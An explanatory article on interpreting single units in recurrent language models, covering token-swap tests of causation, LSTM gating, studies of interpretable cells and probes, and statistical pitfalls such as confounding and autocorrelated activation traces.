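# Testing Which Input Tokens Cause a Unit to Activate in a Recurrent Network

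## Recurrent units and what it means for a token to cause an activation

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from one item to the next. In work on language, the items are tokens, which may be characters, bytes, words or pieces of words. Each number in the state is a unit (many papers say "neuron" or "cell"), and the values that a unit takes over the length of a text are its activation trace. Some traces follow patterns that a person can recognise, and researchers then want to know which tokens cause the changes. Most research on single recurrent units dates from 2015 to 2021. Transformers, which do not use recurrence, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language modelling.

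The blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) gives a well-known example. Karpathy trained a network to predict the source text of Wikipedia character by character. In that text, "" begins a link to another article and "" ends it. He coloured unseen text by the value of one unit at a time and found a unit that was high inside links and low outside them. It stayed low after the first "[" and rose only after the second. Karpathy guessed that a different unit counted the brackets. He also called such conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the state is large and spreads its information over many units.

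The coloured text does not establish that the second bracket caused the unit to activate. In a short passage, a unit that responded to any doubled punctuation mark could produce the same colours, and the passage doesn't show what the unit would have done if some other character had been there. Testing this requires changing one or both brackets, running the text through the same network again and comparing the activations.

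### How the state passes from one token to the next

In the simplest recurrent network the new state is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is a vector that stands for the token at position $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the state left over from the previous position, and the two $W$ matrices hold weights that training has fixed. The same weights apply at every position, and the state starts at zero. Karpathy illustrates the point of the arrangement with the word "hello". After the first "l" the right prediction is another "l", and after the second it is "o". The input is identical both times, so only the state can make the difference. Since each state feeds the next, the state at position $t$ depends on every token up to $t$. It cannot depend on later tokens, unless the designers have added a second network that runs through the text backwards.

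Karpathy's bracket unit belongs to a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which keeps two vectors where the simple network keeps one. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, the research paper that accompanied the blog post, give the update as

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\tanh(c_t)$$

with each multiplication carried out unit by unit. Here $c$ is the cell state and $h$ the hidden state. At every step the network computes $f$, $i$, $o$ and $g$ afresh from the current input and the previous hidden state. The first three are gates, numbers between 0 and 1:

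- The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell value survives. Despite its name, a high value means that the cell remembers.
- The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g$, which lies between −1 and 1, enters the cell.
- The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state.

The original LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) note in *LSTM*, their comparison of LSTM variants. Gers and colleagues added it in 2000. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate* (2018), they had realised that cell values might otherwise grow without limit until the network broke down. The gate matters here because it lets a token end a response as well as start one.

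Whether a unit counts as active can depend on whether we look at its cell state or its hidden state. The cell state is the memory, and the hidden state is the part of it that the rest of the network receives. The exception is versions with "peephole" connections, described by Greff and colleagues, which let the gates use the cell state directly. A cell can hold a large value for fifty characters while its output gate is near zero, which keeps the hidden state near zero too. If the gate opens at a comma, the hidden state jumps there, even though the cell stored the value fifty characters earlier. The blog post colours text by the hidden state, while the paper colours it by $\tanh(c)$. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate was consistently open or consistently shut, so the two traces of one cell can differ a good deal, and anyone making a claim about a unit should specify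 which trace they mean.

Unrolling the cell equation from a zero start gives

$$c_t = \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t} f_k\Big)\, i_s\, g_s$$

Each token adds $i_s g_s$ to the cell, and every later forget gate shrinks that contribution. With the gate at 0.9, about 12% is left after 20 tokens. At 0.99, about 82% is left after 20 tokens and 13% after 200. Karpathy and colleagues found several cells whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes them close to pure accumulators.

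The gates and candidate values in the sum depend on earlier tokens through the hidden state, so its terms do not show what each token contributed. A token may write nothing into a cell and still determine whether a later token can. The same is true of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM with a single state vector and an update gate that blends old and new values.

### The token effect

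Write $a_{j,t}(x)$ for the activation of unit $j$ at position $t$ on text $x$, and $x^{s \to v}$ for the same text with the token at position $s$ replaced by $v$. The token effect is the difference

$$a_{j,t}(x) - a_{j,t}(x^{s \to v})$$

Suppose a bracket unit has an activation of 0.9 just after the second "[", and 0.1 at the same position when a space replaces that bracket. The token effect is then 0.8. A trained network gives the same activations every time it runs on the same input with the same weights, the same starting state and any training noise switched off. Running it once on each input and subtracting the activations therefore gives the token effect for that pair with no sampling error.

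Few sciences can observe the same case both with and without a suspected cause. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day, but a researcher can run a neural network both ways. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses this point to defend the counterfactual idea of cause, on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Many rival theories arose because the case without C is hard to observe, which is not true in a neural network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, seem more cautious, holding that claims about what would have happened on one particular input remain largely unverifiable when nobody has observed the intervention. That concern mostly does not apply to a token swap, because a researcher can run it and observe the result. Their warning that a finding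 about one input does not by itself establish anything about other inputs still applies.

The effect of a token is always relative to the token that replaces it. Replacing the second bracket with a space, a "(" or a "{" may give three different results, and none of these replacements is neutral. Testing every replacement is usually computationally feasible. The *War and Peace* model of Karpathy and colleagues has a vocabulary of 87 characters, so testing every single-character substitution in a 100-character passage takes 8,600 runs.

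One way around this is to average over many examples. In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Hermans and Schrauwen ran their networks on pairs of texts that were identical except for one randomly substituted character. They tracked the distance between the two hidden states as the text went on, averaging over 50,000 instances. This measures how long the effect of a typical typo lasts in a layer, but not how a bracket affects a single unit.

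Another way to test a token's effect is to delete it. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) removed one word at a time from image captions. They defined a word's omission score as one minus the cosine similarity between the network's final states with and without that word. Deletion avoids having to choose a substitute, but it also moves every later word one step earlier and often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so it is a different intervention from replacement.

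The surrounding text matters as much. Kádár and colleagues studied a GRU network with two pathways, one predicting features of the captioned image and the other predicting the next word. In the image pathway, word identity alone explained 48% of the variance in omission scores on held-out captions, and adding grammatical function and position explained more. Several frequent nouns had large scores as the subject of a sentence but small ones as the second member of a conjunction, like "baby" in "a cow and its baby eating grass". These scores describe the whole state rather than single units, and they come from different captions, which vary in other ways too. Still, they are a good reason to say where a word appeared when describing its effect.

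A token effect of zero also doesn't prove that the token plays no causal role. Mueller borrows an example from philosophy in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so removing one changes nothing, and the simple test identifies neither as a cause. Mueller is discussing components inside a network, but the same problem arises with tokens. If "awful" and "dreadful" appear in one sentence and each is enough to push a unit to the flat end of its range, replacing either one will barely change the activation. The remedy is to replace both, and also to insert each word alone into a sentence that has neither. Mueller concedes that parallel causes in networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He also concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated the strict case, where removing either cause alone changes nothing, in a large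 language model.

### Triggering, enabling, sustaining and ending a response

An earlier token can affect a unit's response in four ways: it can trigger the response, enable a later token to trigger it, sustain it, or end it. If Karpathy's interpretation of his unit is right, the second "[" triggers the response and the first enables it. The first "[" would leave the unit's activation unchanged when it arrives, but without it the second would have no effect. In an LSTM, the first bracket could raise the value of another unit, which then opens the link unit's input gate when the next bracket arrives.

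Replacing either bracket keeps the unit's activation low just after the second bracket, so the two tokens have the same effect at that point. If the full response is 0.8, each bracket has an effect of 0.8. The two effects sum to twice the response, so token effects are not shares of a total. Timing distinguishes the trigger from the enabler. Replacing the second bracket, the trigger, makes the activation traces of the original and modified runs diverge at the replaced position, while replacing the first, the enabler, makes them diverge one character later.

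A token that sustains a response is easy to confuse with one that merely doesn't end it. Inside a link, the unit stays high over a dozen letters, but the letters may contribute nothing, since a forget gate near 1 preserves the value whatever the input. Replacing the letters distinguishes the two cases. If the unit stays high with almost any substitute, the original letter wasn't sustaining the response. Tokens of a certain kind sustain the response if it lapses when they stop arriving. A token ends the response if the unit drops when it arrives but stays high when another token takes its place.

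Hermans and Schrauwen describe a response in which tokens seem to play several of these roles. They tracked the score their network gave to a closing parenthesis as the next character. In one passage, the top layer's contribution to that score rose at the opening parenthesis, stayed high for 296 characters and fell as soon as the parenthesis closed. A full stop inside the parentheses also ended the response, though the points in abbreviations such as "e.g." did not. When a parenthesis opened a sentence, the response never started, so the opening parenthesis needed something before it. These observations were made on ordinary text and concern a layer's output rather than a single unit. They suggest which tokens to swap, but the swaps would still be needed to confirm the roles.

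The token at which a unit is active is therefore not necessarily the token that made it active. Colouring text by activation makes the two easy to confuse, because the colour marks the character being read at the time, whatever caused the activation. Kádár and colleagues plotted units whose activation rose at a word on a certain topic and kept its value until the caption ended, even over unrelated words. They also found a unit whose strongest responses all came after the preposition within phrases such as "on a grass". Listing the tokens at which a unit peaks would misdescribe both kinds of unit.

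### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement "This unit detects link brackets, and the network uses it to close them" combines three claims: that a token caused the activation, that a particular feature of the token was responsible, and that the activation affects the network's output.

The token effect is evidence about whether the token caused the activation, but only for the text and replacement tested. It doesn't show which feature of the token matters, because a swap changes every property of the token at once. For example, the second "[" is a square bracket, a punctuation mark and a repeat of the character before it. Testing doubled parentheses, doubled letters and a "[" after some other character would help separate these properties. This is harder with words, since changing one feature of a text may take several edits, each of which can disturb something else.

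In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) faced this problem with restaurant reviews. They asked people to rewrite 2,299 reviews so that one aspect changed, such as food quality, while the rest of the visit stayed the same. Five other people checked each result, and the final dataset had 15,089 texts in total. The effect of a concept on a classifier is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts in a pair, averaged over pairs for a general figure. The same subtraction works for a unit's activation. The method depends on the pairs differing in the intended feature and little else, which is why they paid for human editing and checking.

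Testing whether a unit's activation affects the output requires changing the unit itself, either by ablation (holding it at a constant) or by patching (giving it the value it had on another text). Changing the input is not enough, because a different token changes the whole state, often hundreds of units, and any change in the prediction may have come through the others.

Showing that a token affects a unit and that the unit affects the output does not establish that the token affects the output. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he does not survive because of the boulder, since he would have lived without it. Similarly, a token may raise the activation of one unit that makes "]" more likely and another that makes it less likely by the same amount. The token then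 affects the first unit, and that unit affects the output, but the token has no net effect on the probability of "]". Establishing the whole chain requires measuring the token's effect on the output directly, then swapping the token while holding the unit at its old value to see how much of that effect passes through the unit.

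## What activations on ordinary text show

Most claims about what a recurrent unit responds to started from ordinary text. A researcher runs a novel or an encyclopaedia through a trained network, records every unit's activation trace, and looks for units whose values correlate with a feature of the text. The researcher doesn't change the input, so this can show only that the activation and the feature occur together. The methods range from inspecting text coloured by activation to fitting regressions, and some rule out far more alternative explanations than others.

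### Cells found by colouring text

Karpathy and colleagues used two texts with very different amounts of structure. The first was *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters and is almost entirely plain English. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel, which is full of brackets, comments and indentation. They shuffled its files and joined them into a single text of 6,206,996 characters. On each text, they trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one to three layers to predict the next character, then examined individual cells in the best LSTMs.

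Several cells had easily recognisable patterns. One started each line at a high value and fell slightly with every character until the next newline, so its value tracked the length of the line so far. Others turned on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an "if", or inside strings and comments. Another became more active as the code's indentation increased.

Surprisingly, the quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. During training, Karpathy and colleagues calculated how earlier steps contributed to each prediction error, but only up to 100 characters back. The calculation for an error at a closing quotation mark therefore could not directly include an opening mark 230 characters earlier. They hypothesize that such cells first develop on quotations shorter than 100 characters and then also work on longer ones. A forget gate that stayed near 1 would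 make this possible.

A cell that holds its value for 230 characters can't depend only on the last few letters, but this doesn't show what it does depend on. Speech in a novel has more questions and more uses of "I" and "you" than narration does, so a cell that accumulated signs of dialogue would also be high inside quotations. Such a cell would change gradually, so a sharp switch at the quotation mark would be evidence against this explanation. Even if the cell does switch sharply, the mark alone can't determine whether it turns on or off, because a straight quotation mark is the same character at both ends of a quotation. The cell must also depend on something earlier, perhaps its own previous value or the space before the mark.

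The same paper also has evidence that the networks as a whole use distant characters. Karpathy and colleagues compared them with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it. The recurrent networks had lower test loss, at 1.077 against 1.195 on the novel and 0.84 against 0.889 on the code. The LSTM's advantage was clearest on special characters that depend on distant context. Some part of the state must therefore carry older information that affects the predictions, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the quote cell is that part.

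Karpathy picked four neurons from the Wikipedia network for the blog post. The first was the link unit described earlier. The second was high inside web addresses and low outside them. The third changed roughly linearly from the start of a link to its end, and he thought it might help the network track its position within the link. The fourth dropped sharply after the first "w" of "www", and he suggested that the network might use it to determine whether to produce another "w". He hedged these readings with "likely", "might" and, in one case, "(perhaps?)", and he noted that many other neurons made no sense to him.

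According to the "www" reading, the first "w" makes the neuron drop, and the drop affects the next prediction. The picture is consistent with both claims but doesn't establish either. More ordinary text could still refute the first claim as stated. For example, if the neuron stays level at the "w" of "window", a "w" alone is not enough to make it drop.

Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interpretable, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512, but he gave no criterion for counting a cell as interpretable. Someone who looks through hundreds of traces and keeps the clearest will also keep some that match a pattern by chance in the passage shown, so each interpretation needs to be checked on text that wasn't used to select the cell. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, built his own version of the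 character-level network and called the neuron section "amazing", although his post is mainly about how the set-up differs from that of current language models.

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) made this kind of search more systematic. The user selects a phrase and a threshold, and the tool finds the units whose activations stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. It then searches a large dataset for other stretches of text where the same units are on together. If the user selected a noun phrase and the matches are a mix of noun phrases and verbs, the user has a reason to drop the idea that those units mark noun phrases. Strobelt and colleagues present the tool as a way to form and refine hypotheses, and say that refining one may mean rejecting it.

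### Lists of top-activating inputs

A researcher can also start from a unit, run a large body of text through the network, sort every position by the unit's activation, and read the contexts at the top of the list. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, did this for an LSTM with one layer of 256 units, trained on the first seven million characters of English Wikipedia. They fed the training text back in and kept the five contexts with the largest absolute activation for each unit. They could see a pattern in the lists for about 40 units, or 16% of the layer.

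They named one of these the punctuation unit, because its top five contexts all end in a closing bracket or a full stop. But a year comes just before the mark in each one, as in "in 1921." and "(1993-1998)", so the list fits "the end of a year" equally well. Another unit seemed to recognise contexts likely to precede "-ion" and its variants. Its list includes "was accommoda" and "Reyes introdu", which would more naturally continue as "accommodated" and "introduced", so the unit may depend on the Latinate stem, whatever ending follows. Both alternatives come from rereading the lists, and five examples are too few to tell whether they or the original interpretations are correct.

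Kementchedjhieva and Lopez looked more closely at their "word unit", whose top contexts end in "predictions", "relativism", "contributions", "contract" and "connections". When they plotted its activation over part of a sentence, it often peaked on the last letter of a word, but it also peaked after "it" inside "its" and after "according" inside "accordingly". They considered whether the unit signals the end of a familiar, repeated string of letters or predicts that a space comes next. In ordinary English the two usually coincide, since most familiar strings are words and a space follows most words.

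They concluded that the familiar-string explanation was more plausible, for two reasons. First, the unit did not peak at the closing bracket in their example, even though a closing bracket is a good sign that a space will follow. Second, over the entire training set, the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability the network gave to a space as the next character was only 0.08. A straight-line relation with that probability therefore accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation (0.08² ≈ 0.006).

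The correlation is strong evidence that the unit does not simply reflect the network's prediction of a space. It is weaker evidence that the unit plays no part in that prediction, because a unit can raise the probability of a space in some contexts and be outweighed by other units in others. The correlation supports the familiar-string explanation only indirectly, by weakening the rival explanation. A direct test would compare the unit's activation at the end of a common string with its activation at the end of an invented one, with the same text before both.

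Another experiment by Kementchedjhieva and Lopez fits the familiar-string explanation but concerns the whole hidden state. They trained a second network to split words into meaningful parts using the states of the first. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found, on a scale to 100. The network scored 68.9 on boundaries where the letters so far could be a complete word, as in "drink+ing", and 27.6 where they could not, as in "dis+like". It also split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". The states carry information about familiar words, but the second network had access to all 256 units, so the result doesn't show how much of that information came from the word unit.

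A top-activating list also depends on the text that the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, a transformer, by searching several corpora for the sentences that most activated the same neuron. A neuron seemed to encode a recognisable concept in one corpus but an unrelated concept in another. They call this an illusion because the neuron appears to encode one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex.

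Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on sentences with some complicated mixture of properties. A corpus of encyclopaedia articles contains only some of those sentences, and they may all be about sport. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) gives a strong summary of their conclusion, which is that none of the concepts found in the separate datasets reflects what an individual neuron encodes.

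The geometric part of the explanation may not apply to recurrent networks, but the part about corpora doesn't depend on the type of network, and it applies to the lists above. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez searched only Wikipedia, where years are common and often appear in brackets or at the end of a sentence. Repeating the search on novels or source code would be an easy check on the punctuation unit. If the same theme appeared there, it would be better supported, but the evidence would still be a set of texts in which many properties vary at once.

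### The average response to a word

Top-activating lists use only the extremes of a unit's range, and they misdescribe units that hold a value over later words. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided both problems by measuring changes. Their tool, RNNVis, takes every occurrence of a word in a body of text and averages the change in the unit when that word arrives:

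$$\hat{s}_j(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,x_t = w}\big(a_{j,t} - a_{j,t-1}\big)$$

Here $N_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs. Ming and colleagues call the quantity above the expected response of unit $j$ to the word. For an LSTM, they calculate it from the cell state. They describe a unit by the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative.

They applied it to a two-layer LSTM with 600 cells per layer, trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. In the last layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of responses across the cells, while "for" produced a very different one. They took this to mean that the network had learned to distinguish pronouns from prepositions. They also found that a single word generally changes almost every unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to many words, so a short list of words leaves out much of what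 a unit does.

The expected response compares a unit's activation with its own value one step earlier, whereas a token effect compares the unit's activations at the same position in two texts. The two can differ. For example, the line-length cell's value falls with every ordinary character, so the expected responses to "e" and "a" are both negative. But if the cell only counts characters, replacing an "e" with an "a" doesn't change its value, so the token effect is zero.

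An average response can also differ from every actual response. For example, a link unit might not change at the first "[" and then rise by 0.8 at the second. If brackets always come in pairs in the text, the unit's expected response to "[" is 0.4, even though it never rises by 0.4 at any single bracket. Ming and colleagues partly guard against this by plotting the spread of responses as well as the average. One shaded band covers the middle half of the responses, and a wider one runs from the 9th to the 91st percentile. A wide spread suggests that the response depends on the preceding words.

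Comparing two words is also difficult because the change in a unit depends on the network's state before the word as well as on the word itself. "He" often starts a clause, while "for" often follows a noun or a verb, so the network reads them in different states. Part of the difference between their average changes may come from those states, which makes the preceding text a confounder. Feeding both words to the network after the same set of preceding texts would remove this confounder, but many of the resulting sequences would never occur in ordinary text.

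### Predicting word boundaries from one unit

A probe measures how well a text feature can be predicted from a unit's activation, rather than how the unit changes when a word arrives. In *Tabula nearly rasa*, Hahn and Baroni (2019) used probes to look for units that track word boundaries. They trained character-level networks on English, German and Italian Wikipedia with all the spaces deleted. These networks never had to predict a space, so predicting spaces cannot explain any boundary units in them. This set-up also bears on the word unit of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez.

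To find candidate units, Hahn and Baroni drew 10,000 positions from the training text, half of them at the last letter of a word. They then calculated each unit's correlation with a variable that is 1 at the end of a word and 0 elsewhere. The highest correlations in the LSTMs were 0.58 for English, 0.69 for German and 0.57 for Italian. In simple recurrent networks they were 0.40, 0.46 and 0.46. Only a few units in each network had high correlations. Hahn and Baroni missed these units in an early version of the analysis because they had arbitrarily required a correlation of at least 0.70. They looked again only after a reviewer encouraged them to. Other reports that no unit tracks some feature may also depend on the threshold the researcher chose.

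They then trained the simplest possible probe on the best unit in each network. It learns one threshold and uses it to separate word ends from other positions. For comparison, they trained another probe on the whole hidden layer. The first test used running text, with 1,000 characters for training the probe and a million for testing it. The second used equal numbers of word ends and other positions, and no word in the test data had appeared in the probe's training data. The scores of Hahn and Baroni are F1 for running text and percentage accuracy for the balanced test:

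| Probe | Running text, English | Running text, German | Running text, Italian | Balanced, English | Balanced, German | Balanced, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one unit | 87.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, whole layer | 93.0 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Simple network, one unit | 65.6 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 71.4 |
| Simple network, whole layer | 90.5 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 76.8 | 75.8 | 75.9 |

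The running-text scores are high for a probe that uses one activation value and one cut-off. If one character in five ends a word, a probe that labelled every position a boundary would have an F1 of about 33. The two tests use different measures, so the difference between 87.7 and 77.5 doesn't mean performance fell by ten points. The LSTM units score well above the 50% chance level in the balanced test.

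This is better evidence than a coloured passage. Hahn and Baroni chose each unit on one set of text and tested it on another, so luck in the choice can't explain the scores. The balanced test also prevents the probe from succeeding by learning which activations go with particular words. However, the test words were new only to the probe. The network's training text contained hundreds of millions of words and probably included many of them. The boundary unit could still depend on how familiar a string is, as Kementchedjhieva and Lopez proposed for their word unit.

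Hahn and Baroni examined the 30 most common cases in which the German unit missed a boundary. In 24 of them the words formed a very frequent sequence, such as "bis zu" ("up to"), and three were city names such as "Los Angeles". The most common false boundaries came after pieces that recur in many words, such as "haupt" ("main") in "Hauptstadt" ("capital city"), or after short words inside longer ones, such as "sie" ("she") in "sieben" ("seven"). They concluded that the unit tracks salient linguistic boundaries at several levels, of which the ends of words are the most common.

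A unit that tracked the network's uncertainty about the next character, rather than linguistic boundaries, would make much the same errors, because the next letter is usually hard to predict at the end of a familiar string but easy to predict in the middle of "Los Angeles". A first check would be to compare the unit's activations with the network's own predictions, as Kementchedjhieva and Lopez did for the space character. A better check would use texts in which a word ends but the next letter is nearly certain.

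Hahn and Baroni also say that the networks "devote" a specialised unit to boundaries because tracking them is important. The probe shows that an outside observer can read boundaries from the unit, but not that the network's later computations depend on it. In most of the tests, the whole layer contained a good deal of boundary information that the single unit lacked. Every single-unit probe, including those for sentiment and grammatical number, leaves open whether the network uses the unit being probed.

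### Predicting the number of tokens read

In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) looked for units that count. Their network read a fixed-length sequence and then had to name the middle token, rather than predict the next word. An obvious solution is to count to the middle and store the token there until the end. They examined a 100-unit LSTM that had trained on 300-token sequences from the Penn Treebank and performed the task perfectly.

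A linear regression on the network's activations predicted how many tokens it had read so far. Using the whole cell state, the regression had an $R^2$ of 0.998, meaning it accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the count. If that figure covers all 300 positions, the typical error is about four tokens. Neuron 77 alone had an $R^2$ of 0.919, and neuron 61 alone had 0.901. On a randomly chosen test sequence that the network got right, the activations of both neurons rose linearly up to the middle token and then fell to nearly zero.

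That shape makes the single-unit $R^2$ values hard to interpret. If a unit is near zero at the start and again throughout the second half, a linear fit to its activation cannot recover the count over the full sequence. For an idealised trace of that shape, $R^2$ over all 300 positions would be about 0.2. If the plotted sequence is typical, the high values make sense only for the first half, where an $R^2$ of 0.919 means a typical error of about 12 tokens. Neuron 77 would then be a rough counter up to the middle of the sequence, and the rest of the state would make the count more precise.

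In ordinary text, some words are more common at the start of a passage than later on, so a unit that responded to those words could appear to count. Liu and colleagues ruled out this explanation for the rise in activation by testing the network on sequences drawn at random from the 100 rarest words in the vocabulary, where the words carry no information about position. A smooth drift in activation unrelated to counting would still correlate strongly with the number of tokens read, since that number also rises steadily.

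Liu and colleagues go further, claiming that the LSTM solves the task by explicitly using some of its neurons to count. The sudden fall at the middle token supports this claim, because the network needs to find that position and a general drift would not be expected to end there. But other units could have found the position, and the fall could be a side effect of storing the token. Holding neuron 77 at a fixed value during the first half would help decide between these explanations. If the network then stored the wrong token, or none, that would show that its answer depends on that neuron.

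## Why correlations along a text mislead

Suppose a unit is 1 in the second half of every line and 0 in the first half, whatever the line contains. Suppose also that quotations tend to come late in the line, as they might in source code, where a string usually follows a function name. A researcher samples 500 characters from the second halves of lines and 500 from the first halves, and finds that 300 of the late characters and 100 of the early ones are inside quotation marks.

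| Part of the line | Quoted characters | Unit active on | Unquoted characters | Unit active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late half | 300 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Early half | 100 | 0% | 400 | 0% |
| Whole line | 400 | 75% | 600 | 33% |

Over the whole line, the unit is active on 75% of quoted characters and 33% of unquoted ones, a correlation of 0.41. Quotation marks have no effect on the unit, however, and replacing one with a letter would leave the activation trace unchanged. The unit looks like a rough quotation detector because line position is a confounder. Position determines the unit's value, and late characters are more often quoted. The unit is active on every character in the late half of the line and none in the early half, so the difference between quoted and unquoted characters is zero within each half.

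This unit is invented, but the line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found suggests that real networks can track line position too. More text of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake. With a billion characters, the figures would still be 75% and 33%, with a tiny margin of error. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a correlation between A and B is equally consistent with A causing B and with something else causing both.

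Splitting the characters by line position works here because the researcher thought of line position, could measure it, and had quoted and unquoted characters in both halves. But a split into halves can be too coarse to remove the whole effect of position. If the unit's activation instead rose steadily along the line and quotations clustered at the very end, quoted characters in the late half would still have higher activations than unquoted ones. The researcher would then have to compare quoted and unquoted characters in the same column.

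A regression can also adjust for too much. For example, a cell might switch on at an opening quotation mark and hold its value until the closing one. Inside the quotation, its value one character earlier almost entirely predicts its current value. A regression that includes the earlier value will leave almost nothing for the quotation feature to explain, even though the opening mark caused the activation. The mark also caused the earlier value, so adjusting for that value hides the mark's effect.

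### Features that ordinary text does not separate

In Wikipedia's markup, "[" is nearly always doubled. Karpathy interpreted his link unit as one that has to wait for the second bracket before it activates. But a unit that responded to the first bracket with a delay of one character would have the same trace on "[[", because it would activate one step after any "[", whatever came next. Only text such as "[x" would distinguish the two explanations, and the corpus contains hardly any.

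Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, they say, nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without seeing cases where one changes and the other doesn't.

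A large enough corpus will contain some single brackets, but they help less than one might expect from their number. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of their estimated separate effects is about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, because the variance is proportional to $1/(1-r^2)$. A researcher would therefore need roughly 50 times as much text for the same precision.

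The exceptions are also unusual in other ways. A single "[" in Wikipedia's source often begins a link to an outside website, in a footnote or a list at the end of an article. If the link unit behaves differently there, the reason could be the missing second bracket or the surrounding footnote or list. Separating features like these requires new text, such as minimal pairs or sets of sentences in which they vary independently.

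### Neighbouring activations are not independent observations

Quotations really are more common where the line-position unit is active, but the causal interpretation of that correlation is wrong. Long series can also produce strong correlations by chance. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911 and found a correlation of 0.9512. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.147 for 46 unrelated observations, which puts the odds against such a result at many millions to one.

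Some people explained such correlations by saying that both quantities depend on time. Yule disagreed because he didn't regard time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer period, and that the formula was "very badly wrong". The formula assumes that each year's values are independent of the previous year's, but both series fell fairly steadily, so the 46 years provided far fewer than 46 separate pieces of evidence.

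Yule demonstrated the effect with two sine waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but close to +1 or −1 over a very short stretch, because each wave is then almost a straight line. He calculated the correlations for stretches of various lengths, up to nine-tenths of a cycle. At every length, the most common values were those furthest from the true value of zero.

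Activation traces are also autocorrelated, meaning that each value resembles the ones before it. If an LSTM cell has a forget gate fixed at 0.95 and adds an unrelated random amount at each step, its trace is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus the new random amount. Values $k$ steps apart then have a correlation of $0.95^k$. Text features persist as well. If quotations average 100 characters and the gaps between them average 300, then 10,000 characters contain only about 25 quotations.

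For two unrelated series of length $n$, the variance of the sample correlation is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ are the correlations of each series with itself $k$ steps away. If both are first-order autoregressive, with lag-one correlations $a$ and $b$, the terms are $(ab)^{|k|}$ and the sum is $(1+ab)/(1-ab)$. The series therefore provide about as much evidence as

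$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-ab}{1+ab}$$

independent observations. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to work by Bartlett in 1935.

With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.95, 10,000 tokens count as about 512 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 would be five standard errors from zero if the tokens were independent, but with the correction it is only 1.1. With both at 0.99, the 10,000 tokens count as about 100. Because the formula depends on the product $ab$, the reduction is large only when both series change slowly. It is small when a slow unit is tested against a feature such as "this character is an e", since knowing that one character is an "e" barely helps predict the next.

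The formula is less suitable for a unit like the line-length cell, because the cell's trace repeats with every line. Its correlation with itself falls and then rises again one line later. The more general sum above covers this case, but the researcher has to estimate the correlations from the same text, and the estimates are noisy at long lags. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the estimated variance can even be negative. Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with $1/n$, which in effect applies no correction.

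Afyouni and colleagues show how much a correction can matter with real data. They correlated the activity of a region in one person's brain with that of 114 regions in another person's. An uncorrected test at the 5% level found about 35% of the regions significant. Their own correction, which also accounts for relations between the two series at different lags, reduced this to 2.6%.

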